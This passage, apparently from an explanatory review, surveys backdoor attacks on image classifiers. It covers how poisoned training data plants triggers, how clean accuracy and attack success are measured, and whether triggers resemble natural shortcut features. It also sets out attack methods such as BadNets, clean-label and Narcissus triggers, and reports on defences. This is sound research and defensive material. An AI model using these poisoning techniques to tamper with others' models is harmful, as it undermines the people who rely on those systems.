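# Do backdoored models exploit predictive shortcut features, and does avoiding those features cost clean accuracy?

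## What are backdoors, shortcut features and clean accuracy?

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden rule that makes the model give a label an attacker chose in advance whenever an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The model behaves as its owner expects on inputs without the trigger. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Attackers usually plant the backdoor by poisoning, or tampering with some of the network's training examples.

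Networks can learn similar associations without being attacked. If nearly all the cows in a photo collection stand on pasture, a classifier may learn to identify cows by the grass, which is then a shortcut feature for "cow". This similarity to backdoors raises the questions of whether backdoored models work by exploiting features that already predict labels in ordinary data, and whether a model that ignored those features would classify fewer ordinary pictures correctly.

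### Planting a backdoor

Suppose a company owns 50,000 labelled photographs, 5,000 in each of ten classes, including horses and dogs. An attacker who can edit the collection wants to be able to make the classifier label any picture "dog". She chooses a small red square in the corner as her trigger. She pastes it onto 500 pictures from the other nine classes, 1% of the whole set, and changes their labels to "dog". The company doesn't notice and trains its classifier as usual. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) gives much the same example, in which the trained model recognises a photograph of a horse but labels it "dog" once someone adds the red square.

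The training procedure itself needs no alteration. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, write the quantity that training minimises as a sum of two parts:

$$\sum_{\text{clean}} L(f(x), y) \;+\; \sum_{\text{poisoned}} L(f(\tilde{x}), \tilde{y})$$

Here $f$ is the network, $L$ is a penalty for wrong answers, $x$ and $y$ are a clean picture and its label, and the tildes mark the attacker's versions. The left-hand sum is small when the network labels horses as horses, and the right-hand sum is small when it labels anything with a red square "dog". No clean picture has the square, so a network with enough capacity can make both sums small at once.

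The 1% here is the poison fraction, which depends on what it is measured against. After the attack, the "dog" class holds 5,500 pictures, 500 of them fakes, so the attacker has poisoned 1% of the collection but about 9% of that class. Guo and colleagues define both ratios, and readers need to know which one each paper uses before comparing figures.

### BadNets

The method goes back to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). In its 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST counts this as the first backdoor poisoning attack. Gu and colleagues considered outsourced training, in which a user sends a network design and a data set to a contractor and accepts the trained network if it scores well enough on test pictures that the user has kept private. A backdoored network therefore has to pass an accuracy test on clean data, meaning data from the ordinary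 task whose inputs and labels no attacker has changed.

Gu and colleagues first tested the attack on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The trigger was one bright pixel or a small pattern of them in the bottom right corner, which they checked is always dark in the original images. With the single pixel, they tried all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false label. The error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points compared with a network trained on clean data, and in some pairings it fell slightly. On digits with the pixel added, the network missed the attacker's label at most 0.09% of the time. Gu and colleagues report that the attack still worked when triggered images made up 10% of the training set, which is a large share by later standards. Guo and colleagues describe a face-recognition attack, also from 2017, that succeeded more than 90% of the time with a poison fraction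 of about 0.01%.

In the second experiment, which was closer to a real danger, Gu and colleagues poisoned a set of 8,612 images of US traffic signs so that a detector trained on them would classify a stop sign with a sticker on it as a speed-limit sign. The detector without a backdoor scored 90.0% on clean images overall and 88.3% on clean speed-limit signs. The backdoored detectors scored as follows.

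| Sticker | Clean accuracy, average over classes | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Stop signs with sticker read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

*BadNets* says in its introduction that clean accuracy fell by less than 1%. That is true for the yellow square (0.7 points) but not for the bomb (2.9 points). The averages also hide differences between classes. In all three detectors, accuracy on speed-limit signs, the attacker's target class, fell by 3.6 to 12 points, while accuracy on warning signs rose. Each row comes from a single trained detector, so the small differences may be chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for a 12-point drop in one class. The backdoor also worked outside the data set. When Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near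 their office, the detector labelled the sign a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

### Measuring the attack and the ordinary performance

A backdoored model's clean accuracy is the share of clean test inputs that it labels correctly. Its attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs from non-target classes that it assigns to the target label.

In the red square example, suppose the company tests its classifier on 1,000 clean photographs, 100 per class, and the attacker then pastes the square onto the 900 that show no dog. The counts below are invented for illustration.

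| Count | Honestly trained model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images labelled correctly, out of 1,000 | 920 | 917 |
| Triggered non-dog images labelled "dog", out of 900 | 9 | 873 |
| Triggered non-dog images labelled correctly, out of 900 | 820 | 25 |

Clean accuracy is 920/1,000 = 92.0% for the honest model and 917/1,000 = 91.7% for the backdoored one. The attack success rates are 9/900 = 1.0% and 873/900 = 97.0%. These rates exclude pictures of dogs because "dog" is the correct label for them, with or without a backdoor. The honest model's 1% is a baseline. It probably would have mistaken those nine pictures for dogs even without the red square. A trigger that resembles something in nature could produce a much higher baseline, even without poisoned data.

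The last row of the table corresponds to "poisoned accuracy", which is easy to confuse with attack success. To measure it, Khaddaj and colleagues put the trigger on every test image, including those in the target class, and count how often the model predicts the true label. A low value means that the attack worked. With ten classes of equal size, a perfect attack leaves poisoned accuracy at 10%, because images that belong to the target class still count as correct.

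If an attacker relabels horses as dogs, anyone who looks through the training set can spot the mistake. In a clean-label attack, every altered example keeps its correct label. Our attacker would paste the square onto 500 real dog pictures and change nothing else. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) explains that this naive version tends to fail because the network can already classify those pictures by what they show, so learning the trigger does little to improve its predictions. The attacker can fix this by making the dogs harder to recognise, for instance with adversarial perturbation (small pixel changes computed to mislead a network), until the trigger is the easier cue.

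Khaddaj and colleagues poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and measured accuracy on images containing the trigger. Accuracy was 71.7% after a clean-label attack without adversarial changes, 41.9% after one with them, and 12.9% and 10.7% after two attacks that relabelled the images. The trigger evidently has less effect when other features in the image also predict the label.

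### Shortcut features and core features

The cow example comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), a study of how well image recognition carries over to new places. A recognition system labelled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but it missed or misclassified cows on a beach. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) treated such failures as examples of a general problem. They defined a shortcut feature as one that helps a model on test data that resemble the training data but does not help on data that differ systematically. A core feature is part of what defines the class, such as the shape of the cow. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, make nearly the same distinction between core features, which are always part of the object's definition, and "spurious" features, which tend to appear alongside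 the object but are not part of it.

What does it mean for grass to predict "cow"? Treat the feature as a yes-or-no function $\varphi$ of the picture, with $\varphi(x) = 1$ if there is grass in it. The feature predicts the label on clean data if

$$P(y = \text{cow} \mid \varphi(x) = 1) > P(y = \text{cow}).$$

In a hypothetical collection of 500 cow pictures and 500 camel pictures, grass appears in 450 of the cow pictures and 50 of the camel pictures. Cows make up half of the whole collection but 90% of the pictures with grass. A classifier that answered "cow" for grass and "camel" for everything else would get 900 of the 1,000 pictures right without using any information about the animal, but it would label every cow on a beach a camel.

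The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) separates such correlations into those that exist in the world (waterbirds live near water) and those that data collection introduced (all the waterbird pictures happen to carry one photographer's signature). It also notes that whether a correlation is spurious depends on the task. If the task were to classify habitats, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird would be the shortcut.

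Shortcuts are fairly common. Singla and Feizi showed crowd workers 1,160 visual features that a network relied on for 232 classes of ImageNet, a large photo collection with 1,000 classes. The workers judged 160 of the features spurious, and 93 of the 232 classes had at least one. The sample favoured the classes with the highest and lowest accuracy, so the share for ImageNet as a whole may differ. For the class "drake" (male duck), corrupting any of the spurious features cut a standard network's accuracy by more than 40%, while corrupting any of the core features cut it by less than 5%.

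### Three cases to keep apart

The bright pixel on the digits and the red square on the photographs are triggers that never occur in clean data. The 2024 survey also treats them as shortcuts, but ones that correlate with the label only because an attacker distorted the training set. In principle, ignoring such a trigger should not reduce clean accuracy. If a backdoored classifier's answers are changed only on pictures that contain the red square, its clean accuracy stays the same because the clean test set has no such pictures. Real methods for removing backdoors are less precise and may damage other parts of the network.

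An attacker can also use a natural feature as the trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto cat pictures in ImageNet without changing the labels. Adding a hat to other pictures afterwards pushed the model's predictions towards "cat". *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) uses objects already in the photos instead. Public photo collections contain many images in which two objects appear together, and relabelling a suitable subset of them is enough to make one of the objects a trigger. NIST mentions sunglasses and earrings as possible triggers in face recognition.

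Clean data contain hats, and ImageNet has a class for cowboy hats, so a model that ignores them might lose accuracy. That doesn't mean hats predicted the *target* class, cats, before someone pasted them into the images, and nothing in the hat experiment suggests that they did.

Khaddaj and colleagues use the term "natural backdoors" for weaknesses in models that nobody poisoned. They show that adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet model predict "tennis ball". They also cite earlier work on CIFAR-10 in which adding deer antlers to pictures of other things made models more likely to predict "deer". (*Natural Backdoor Datasets* uses a similar phrase, "natural backdoor triggers", for objects that work only after poisoning.) Ignoring a natural backdoor feature could reduce clean accuracy, since the model learned it from clean data while learning the task. Such a feature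 is not necessarily a shortcut. Antlers are a real characteristic of stags, and a model that ignored tennis balls could not recognise the tennis-ball class.

Some triggers sit on a border. A yellow Post-it note is an everyday object, but few stop signs have one.

### Two questions and two costs

For a given trigger and target label, let $\varphi$ be the feature that the trigger switches on. An attack exploits a predictive shortcut only if $\varphi$ predicts the target label on clean data, the backdoored model's output on triggered inputs depends on $\varphi$, and $\varphi$ is not part of what defines the class. The red square does not meet the first condition. It never appears in clean data, so it predicts "dog" only in the poisoned training set.

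To answer the other question, whether avoiding $\varphi$ lowers clean accuracy, we can compare two models trained on the same data with the same network design, one trained as usual and one constrained to ignore $\varphi$. The drop in clean accuracy is the ordinary model's clean accuracy minus the constrained model's. This difference depends heavily on the test data. Clean test pictures come from the same source as the training pictures, so most of the cows in them stand on grass, and a model that ignores grass loses a cue that helps on these pictures. On beach photographs, the constrained model might be more accurate than the ordinary one.

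The accuracy a model loses by avoiding a feature is different from the accuracy it loses by carrying a backdoor. In the invented table, the backdoored model got three fewer clean pictures right than the honest one, so carrying the backdoor lowered clean accuracy by 0.3 points. Suppose the company then trains two more models on clean data. One ignores red squares and gets 920 of the 1,000 clean pictures right, the same as the honest model. The other ignores everything behind the animal and gets 890. Avoiding the square loses no accuracy and avoiding the background loses 3 points, and the 0.3 would not have helped predict either figure. The clean-accuracy results in *BadNets* measure only the effect of carrying a backdoor. Gu and colleagues compared poisoned training with honest training, and they never trained a network to avoid a feature found in clean data.

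## Is a planted trigger just another predictive feature?

In the poisoned training set, all 500 pictures with the red square are labeled "dog", compared with 11% of the set as a whole, so the square predicts that label perfectly. The model trains only on this set, and nothing in it marks the square as worse evidence than ears or fur. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that a trigger is just another feature of the data. They argue that nobody can tell triggers from natural features without assuming something about the data or the attack.

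### Cats in hats

Many earlier defences treated poisoned examples as outliers, an idea from robust statistics, the study of estimation from contaminated data. Statisticians in that field can identify bad points because they know roughly how the good ones are distributed, for instance close to a bell curve, but nobody has a comparable description of photographs.

In the hat experiment, Khaddaj and colleagues pasted hats onto correctly labelled cats. This kind of backdoor can be difficult to detect. Suppose two people supply identical copies of ImageNet in which some of the cats wear hats. One person pasted the hats in to plant a backdoor, while the other had photographs of cats in hats. A program that inspects only the files must classify both copies the same way, so it will be wrong about one of them. The hats in the experiment were computer renderings and only somewhat realistic, but more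 careful editing or an image generator could make them harder to spot.

The tennis ball redirects the predictions of a model that nobody poisoned. Khaddaj and colleagues write that this would count as a backdoor attack by most definitions. A program that flagged every pattern able to redirect predictions would therefore flag tennis balls too, and deleting the pictures that contain them would remove a whole class from the dataset.

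The examples illustrate the claim and make it plausible, but the researchers do not prove that planted triggers are indistinguishable from other predictive features. They also survey existing defences and find that each rests on an assumption that can fail.

| What the defence assumes | Where the assumption fails |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples form separate groups in the network's internal representation | An attacker who knows the defence can design an attack that leaves no such separation |
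| The trigger has a certain size or shape | A hat is neither small nor of a fixed shape |
| Poisoned examples do not help the model with clean ones | Well-constructed clean-label attacks |
| Features with more examples than the attacker can alter are enough for good accuracy (the basis of some certified defences) | Many useful features in real data are rare |

### Predictive in which data?

All of this concerns what someone can infer from a training set. Outside that set, the red square doesn't predict the label. Suppose someone pastes the square onto 1,000 clean photographs picked at random and leaves the labels alone. About 100 of them will show dogs, the same share as in the whole clean collection, so knowing that a picture has the square doesn't help you guess which animal is in it.

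The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* puts the difference formally. It distinguishes a true distribution of observations, $P_{\text{gt}}$, from the distorted distribution $P$ that a data set actually comes from. The link between waterbirds and water exists in $P_{\text{gt}}$. The link between the red square and "dog" appears only in $P$, because the attacker put it there. (Watermarking, in which owners plant a correlation to prove later that a model is theirs, is a harmless way of doing the same.)

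This doesn't refute Khaddaj and colleagues, because the true distribution is not available in practice, as the survey itself notes. Someone who has only the poisoned set cannot tell which of its correlations would hold in $P_{\text{gt}}$. A second collection from a trusted source would help, because it would have no red squares but grass would still be correlated with cows. With enough photographs, it would also show that the correlation between hats and cats was planted, unless cats really do wear hats more often than other animals. But trusting the second collection is itself an assumption about the data, of the kind a defender needs according to the indistinguishability argument.

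In training, a model learns the trigger as it would any other feature, but this gives no reason to expect the trigger to predict anything in clean data.

### The strongest-feature assumption

A defender has to make some assumption about the trigger, and Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming that it is the strongest feature in the training set $S$. A feature is again a yes-or-no function $\varphi$ of the picture. Its support, $\Phi(S)$, is the set of examples in $S$ for which the answer is yes, so the support of the red square is the 500 altered pictures.

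To define strength, they ask what happens when the training set contains more or fewer examples with the feature. Let $f(z; S')$ be the margin on example $z$ of a model trained on a subset $S'$ of the data. The margin is the model's score for the label that $z$ carries minus its highest score for any other label. The feature's output function is

$$g_\varphi(k) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \Phi(S)}\; \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[\, f(z; S') \;\big|\; |\Phi(S')| = k,\; z \notin S' \,\big]$$

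In words, $g_\varphi(k)$ is the average margin on examples with the feature when the model has trained on exactly $k$ other examples that have it. The strength at $k$ is the gain from one more:

$$s_\varphi(k) = g_\varphi(k+1) - g_\varphi(k)$$

If the average margin were 1.00 with 200 examples containing a feature and 1.02 with 201, the feature's strength at 200 would be 0.02. A rare dog breed should be a stronger feature than sky, because each new picture of the breed helps noticeably with the others. If a picture of a horse has a red square and the label "dog", its margin rises as the model becomes surer of "dog", so a feature can be very strong by this definition and useless on clean data.

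The researchers put a small red square on a random 1% of CIFAR-10's training images and relabelled those images as class 0. They then trained 100,000 models, each on a random half of the resulting training set. They grouped the models by how many poisoned images their half happened to contain and averaged the margins within each group. As that number grew, the average margin rose steadily on images with the square but stayed flat on clean images. The flat margin on clean images is consistent with the idea that learning the square neither helps nor harms the ordinary task, at least at this poison fraction.

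The assumption is that, among all features with the same number of examples $p$, the trigger has the highest strength at a particular point $k = \alpha p$, where $\alpha$ is the share of the data in each random subset. The argument for it is that the attack should fail on triggered pictures when the model trains without poisoned examples, and succeed when it trains with all $p$ of them. The curve $g$ must therefore climb steeply somewhere between 0 and $p$, but this doesn't show where, and it doesn't rule out a natural feature that climbs faster. Khaddaj and colleagues reply that such a feature would make a more effective trigger than the planted one, so a defence would have no reason to pick out the planted one instead. The reply is consistent, but it means that a method that deletes the examples of the strongest feature might delete the rare dog breed and reduce clean accuracy.

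### Searching for the trigger

The defender doesn't know which feature to measure, so the method has to search for it. It begins with "datamodels", an earlier technique that gives each pair of training examples a weight $w_{z,i}$: roughly, how much including example $i$ in the training set raises the margin on example $z$. Khaddaj and colleagues prove that, if these weights predict margins accurately, the strength of a feature is close to

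$$\frac{1}{p}\sum_{z \in \Phi}\left(\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i \in \Phi} w_{z,i} \;-\; \frac{1}{n-p}\sum_{i \notin \Phi} w_{z,i}\right)$$

where $n$ is the size of the training set. The bracket compares the average help that an example gets from others with the same feature to the average help that it gets from everything else. Poisoned pictures should form a group whose members help one another a great deal, since a horse with a red square teaches the model to answer "dog" on a frog with a red square.

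Finding the best group exactly is computationally infeasible, so the researchers start from a random group and keep swapping members in and out while the total improves. They repeat this 1,000 times for each of ten group sizes, from 10 to 5,120, and score each training example by how often it ends up in a group. They then delete the top-scoring 10% of examples (20% in one experiment) and retrain. The method takes a lot of computation because each experiment needs 100,000 small networks, which took about a day on 16 graphics processors.

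The experiments covered eight attacks on CIFAR-10. The ranking figure in the table is the chance that a random poisoned example scores above a random clean one, so random guessing would give 50%.

| Attack | Poison fraction | Ranking | Attack success, no defence | Attack success after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling, first trigger | 1.5% | 94.3% | 87.9% | 0.8% |
| Relabelling, first trigger | 5% | 92.3% | 96.4% | 1.4% |
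| Relabelling, second trigger | 1.5% | 74.4% | 50.5% | 1.2% |
| Relabelling, second trigger | 5% | 80.2% | 99.2% | 2.3% |
| Clean-label, perturbed | 1.5% | 93.4% | 15.7% | 0.9% |
| Clean-label, perturbed | 5% | 93.2% | 58.6% | 0.8% |
| Clean-label, unperturbed | 5% | 91.1% | 26.1% | 3.6% |
| Clean-label, unperturbed | 10% | 95.5% | 50.6% | 3.4% |

Deletion stopped all eight attacks and lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 to 3.3 points. This is good evidence that the method works on these attacks, but weaker evidence that being the strongest feature is what makes something a trigger. A rival defence in the same comparison also stopped most of the attacks, and it is based on a quite different assumption, that poisoned examples don't help with clean ones. It reduced attack success to below 1% on six of the attacks, with a smaller loss of clean accuracy, but left it at 9.9% and 26.1% on the other two.

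The second row of the table also omits a failure. Before running the search, Khaddaj and colleagues used their knowledge of which examples were poisoned to check whether the trigger's estimated strength singled those examples out. This check gave 97% or more in seven of the eight experiments, but only 60.9% for the first trigger at 5%, not much better than guessing. In that experiment, a random half of the training set contained about 1,250 of the 2,500 poisoned images. The model learned the trigger so thoroughly from these that another example made no difference, so the trigger's strength was essentially zero. When the researchers trained on random 30% subsets instead, the figure rose to 99.3%. A defender wouldn't know which examples were poisoned, so they couldn't run this check and would have to guess a suitable subset size or try several.

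A trigger can also be a strong feature when the attack mostly fails. The perturbed clean-label attack at 1.5% passed the same check with 99.9%, although its trigger redirected only 15.7% of pictures. The assumption is therefore less closely tied to an attack's success than the argument for it implies.

### How fast networks learn triggers

A trigger's strength depends on the number of examples, but one can also measure how long a network takes to learn it. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set with each of nine attacks and trained a network on each result. They tracked the average loss (the penalty for wrong answers) separately for poisoned and clean examples. In all nine cases, the loss on poisoned examples fell much faster than the loss on clean examples during the first few epochs (passes through the training data). It was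 almost zero after two epochs for all but three attacks, a clean-label attack that overlays a wave pattern and two attacks that work on the network's internal features. The loss on poisoned examples generally fell faster for more effective attacks, and it also fell faster when a larger fraction of the training set was poisoned.

Li and colleagues attribute the network's fast learning of the trigger to the explicit link the attacker adds between one pattern and one label, while the clean set includes difficult pictures that take many epochs to learn. They regard this fast learning as a general weakness of backdoor attacks, since a trigger learned slowly would need more poisoned examples to work.

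Li and colleagues found that a defender can't reliably filter out poisoned examples by stopping training after, say, five epochs and discarding every example with a low loss. Poisoned examples have a lower loss only on average, and some still have a high loss at that stage. Two of the attacks succeed with as few as 50 or 100 poisoned examples, so missing a few is dangerous. Training for longer doesn't help, because after about 20 epochs many clean examples have a low loss as well. Their own method widens the gap in loss between poisoned and clean examples. Whenever the loss on an example drops below 0.5, training pushes it back up, but poisoned examples tend to fall below that threshold anyway. The method then isolates the 1% of examples with the lowest loss and trains the network to unlearn them.

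Fast learning only partly sets triggers apart from natural features. The comparison is between poisoned examples and the average clean example, and that average includes hard cases. A comparison with clean pictures that contain a strong natural shortcut, such as cows on grass, would be more informative. *Navigating Shortcuts* cites simplicity bias, the tendency of training to settle on whatever is easiest to learn, as one reason models pick up shortcuts. If that is right, some natural shortcuts should also produce a quick drop in loss, and a defender who deleted everything learned early would lose them along with the trigger.

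### When a model learns the task but not the trigger

A trigger that really was part of the ordinary task would be hard to avoid learning. Any model good enough for the task would pick it up on the way. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor learning curves*, give some evidence against this. They introduced the poisoned data gradually, by training models to minimise

$$L(D_{\text{clean}}, w) + \beta\, L(D_{\text{poisoned}}, w) + \lambda\, \Omega(w)$$

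Here $w$ denotes the model's weights, and $\beta$ sets how much the poisoned examples count, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as clean ones). The last term is regularisation, a penalty on large weights that keeps the model simple, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. Plotting the loss on triggered test images against $\beta$ gives a backdoor learning curve. The more steeply the curve falls at the start, the more readily the model learns the backdoor.

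Most of the experiments used simple classifiers on two-class tasks, such as telling a handwritten 7 from a 1 or an aeroplane from a frog, with 1,500 training images per task. The curves fell faster when the attacker poisoned more of the data (1%, 10% or 20%), when the trigger was larger or more visible, and when regularisation was weaker. The loss on clean test images barely changed in models flexible enough to learn both tasks. Cinà and colleagues also found a range of strongly regularised settings in which clean accuracy stayed high and the backdoor mostly failed. In the linear classifiers, the weights grew as the model learned the backdoor, so learning it required a more complex model than the ordinary task did.

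This is compatible with the finding that backdoors are easy to learn, though the two seem to conflict. Suppose that a linear classifier reads pixels directly and that the trigger must add an amount $m$ to the score of the attacker's label. If the trigger has $n$ fully bright pixels, the penalty (the sum of the squared weights) is smallest when each pixel has a weight of $m/n$, which gives $n \times (m/n)^2 = m^2/n$. This is $m^2/9$ for a 3 × 3 patch and $m^2/36$ for a 6 × 6 patch. A small patch needs large weights to outweigh the rest of the picture, and those weights do nothing for clean digits, which are dark in that corner. A heavy enough penalty therefore outweighs the benefit of learning the rule. Larger triggers are easier to plant because they incur a smaller penalty.

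The result holds less well for deep networks. Cinà and colleagues also fine-tuned two standard image networks, ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50, on ten ImageNet classes, and used shorter training to keep the networks simple.

| Network | Epochs | Attack success, 5% poisoned | Clean accuracy, 5% poisoned | Attack success, 15% poisoned | Clean accuracy, 15% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10 | 41.6% | 95.9% | 88.0% | 95.7% |
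| ResNet-18 | 50 | 52.6% | 97.4% | 88.9% | 97.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 10 | 72.0% | 97.8% | 94.4% | 98.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 50 | 80.7% | 98.8% | 95.1% | 98.9% |

None of these networks is safe. Training ResNet-18 for 10 epochs instead of 50 reduced attack success by 11 points and clean accuracy by 1.5 points at the lower poison fraction, but barely changed attack success at the higher one. The slope measure, which runs from −1 to 1, was above 0.99 for all eight networks when the researchers estimated it near $\beta = 0$, so it barely distinguishes them. The simple classifiers show that a model can learn a task without learning a planted trigger, but these experiments don't establish whether deep networks can.

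### What the backdoored network responds to

So far "the trigger" has meant the pattern that the attacker chose, but the network may have learned something broader. A model backdoored with a red square might respond to any reddish patch, and reddish patches, unlike the square, occur in clean photographs.

In *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) looked for such substitutes without using the original trigger or the training data. In their main example, they trained classifiers to tell pandas from aeroplanes, planted a backdoor with "aeroplane" as the target, and altered panda pictures until the classifier got them wrong. With an ordinary network, the alterations look like noise. They therefore added a smoothing procedure, which makes many copies of a picture with random noise added, removes the noise with a separate network,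 and takes the classifier's most common answer. Alterations that fool the smoothed classifier tend to be visible to a person.

On the backdoored classifiers, these altered pandas showed distinct blotches of colour. When Sun and colleagues repeated the exercise with triggers of different colours, the blotches mostly matched the trigger, except when the trigger was random noise. They then cut out a blotch, or made a plain patch in its colour, and pasted it onto other test pictures. These patches worked about as well as the original trigger, and sometimes better. Blotches were much rarer on a clean classifier, and the researchers report that the attack did not work on clean classifiers. The backdoored network had learned to respond to colour, a coarser feature than the trigger the attacker planted, but the comparison with clean classifiers suggests that it would not have done so without the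 poisoning.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the method has limits. It applies to patch triggers, but not directly to those that warp or blend the whole image. It also needs a person to choose the blotches, and the researchers may have chosen better than others would because they know what to look for.

Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*. They argue that poisoning opens up a region of the network's internal representation that many different patterns can reach. They defined the backdoor direction as the difference between the network's average internal activations on images with the trigger and on the same images without it. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, moving the activations 60% of the distance along this direction raised the average probability of the target label from about 7% to about 90%, and moving them the full distance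 raised it to nearly 100%. They then computed small pixel changes that push an image both towards the target label and along the backdoor direction. Across three data sets, two networks and four attacks, these changes produced the target label in 63% to 100% of cases.

The computed changes also worked after attempts to repair the network. On CIFAR-10, one defence, which fine-tunes the network while disturbing its neurons, cut the success rate of the original triggers to between 9% and 21%, but the computed changes still succeeded 74% to 87% of the time. After another defence, which uses a clean network as a teacher, the original triggers succeeded 8% to 10% of the time and the computed changes 63% to 85%. Abad and colleagues conclude that the defences removed the trigger but left the backdoor in place.

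The computed changes may have succeeded because ordinary networks are vulnerable to small changes of this kind, whether or not anyone has poisoned them. They were also computed afresh for every picture, whereas a trigger usually means one pattern or rule that the attacker fixes in advance. Abad and colleagues tested the original triggers on clean models, where they succeeded only at the rate of chance, but they report no test on clean models of computed changes aimed at the target label. Without that control, nobody can say how much of the success is due to the backdoor. Sun and colleagues made a more modest claim and had a better control. Some of Abad and colleagues' results suggest that a good part of the success isn't due to the backdoor. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the weakest of the four backdoors, which slightly warps the picture, succeeded only 60% of the time with its own trigger.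 The computed changes succeeded on that model 100% of the time, and a standard attack that made no use of the backdoor direction reached 99% with a much smaller change to the pixels.

Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2024), in *Be Persistent*, compared whole networks instead of individual triggers. They recorded which neurons in a network tend to be active together, linked the most closely correlated ones, and measured how long each loop of linked neurons persisted as they relaxed the threshold for a link. Models that relied on gender to predict attributes such as blond hair had more persistent loops than models trained to avoid doing so. In an appendix, the researchers trained 70 networks on CIFAR-10 for each of eight backdoor attacks and found that almost all the attacks detectably changed the same kind of measure. This is some evidence that backdoors and natural shortcuts are related inside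 the network. But two groups of models can both differ from normal ones without resembling each other, and the measure doesn't identify which features of the picture are responsible.

A more direct test would compare the backdoor direction with the direction of genuine target-class images. If the two largely coincided, the trigger would be activating features the network already uses to recognise the class, whereas if they were far apart, the network would have learned a separate way to produce the label from the poisoned data. Abad and colleagues don't report this comparison. At one point they define the backdoor region as everything the final layer assigns to the target label, which includes genuine members of the class.

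## Do attackers succeed by using features that already predict the target class?

When an attacker pastes a red square onto a horse and relabels it "dog", everything else in the picture is evidence against that label. The easiest way for the model to fit the label is to learn the square, whether or not the square predicted anything before the attack.

Clean-label attacks are a stronger test, because the model can already predict the label from core features without learning the trigger. Arbitrary triggers do badly in these attacks, so if choosing a trigger that predicts the target class in clean data helps an attacker, the benefit should be visible here.

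### Weakening the core features

In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Madry suppressed the features that already predict the target class rather than exploiting them. They kept an arbitrary trigger and made the target-class pictures harder to recognise. Adversarial perturbation worked better for this than using an image generator to blend the pictures with other classes.

Core features compete strongly with arbitrary triggers. *NARCISSUS* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) tested three clean-label attacks with arbitrary triggers on CIFAR-10, including Turner and colleagues' attack. All three reached 90% attack success only when the attacker had altered about 70% of the target class. By then, accuracy on clean pictures of that class had dropped from 94% to about 85%, while every other class stayed above 89%. The network had probably learned less about the class itself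 because most of the class's examples carried a trigger. A nine-point drop in one of ten classes lowers overall accuracy by only 0.9 points.

The perturbations also depend on the network used to compute them. In *Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023) repeated the attack on CIFAR-10 with perturbations computed on VGG-16, a standard image network. The attack succeeded 87.0% of the time against another VGG-16 but 65.8% of the time against a ResNet-18. On larger photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, the attack succeeded less than 1% of the time, even though the researchers had altered 80% of the images in the target class.

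### A trigger fitted to the target class

Zeng and colleagues blame these failures on triggers unrelated to the target class. Their own attack, Narcissus, uses a faint pattern covering the whole picture, computed to make a substitute network more confident about pictures of the target class. They trained the substitute on a different photo collection and then briefly on target-class pictures, so the attacker needs no examples of the victim's other classes. They describe the pattern as something like the most representative feature of the class.

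Narcissus needs very few poisoned pictures. On CIFAR-10, 25 altered bird pictures (0.05% of the training set) made the network label 97.4% of triggered pictures "bird". Clean accuracy was 95.2%, compared with 95.6% for a network trained on clean data. With the same number of poisoned pictures, the three arbitrary triggers succeeded between 1.4% and 3.2% of the time. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, 50 altered pictures gave 85.8% success, and clean accuracy fell from 64.8% to 64.7%. In all these Narcissus tests, the trigger was three times as strong at test time as in the training pictures.

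This seems to be good evidence that predictive features help attackers, but it has gaps. The researchers fitted the pattern to a network's responses but didn't measure whether it occurs more often in clean bird pictures than in others, as it would have to if it predicted the label. A substitute that had not trained on any target-class pictures also produced a trigger with 85.9% success. Detailed knowledge of the class is unlikely to explain that success, although the researchers still optimised the trigger on pictures of birds.

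It is also unclear how an unpoisoned network responds to the pattern. Zeng and colleagues list an attack success rate of 0.44% for such a network, but they give the same figure alongside a different set of triggers. If the figure refers to the Narcissus trigger, the pattern rarely makes a network predict the target class until poisoning links the two.

Zeng and colleagues go further and claim that removing the trigger would inevitably reduce accuracy, because it is as persistent as the real features of the class. They infer this from a repair method that alternates between searching for triggers and training the network to ignore them. After some rounds, the patterns it found began to resemble recognisable objects, and clean accuracy fell before the backdoor was gone. This shows that the method damaged useful features, but not that the trigger was one of them. The researchers could have tested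 that by training a network on clean data while making it ignore the trigger, but they did not.

### A trigger designed without data

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, took almost the opposite approach. They looked for a pattern that would stand out from natural images in general, without using any images to find it. Let $\delta$ be the pattern, $\alpha$ its strength and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of natural images, which records how pixel values vary together. Their measure of how well the pattern separates triggered pictures from clean ones is

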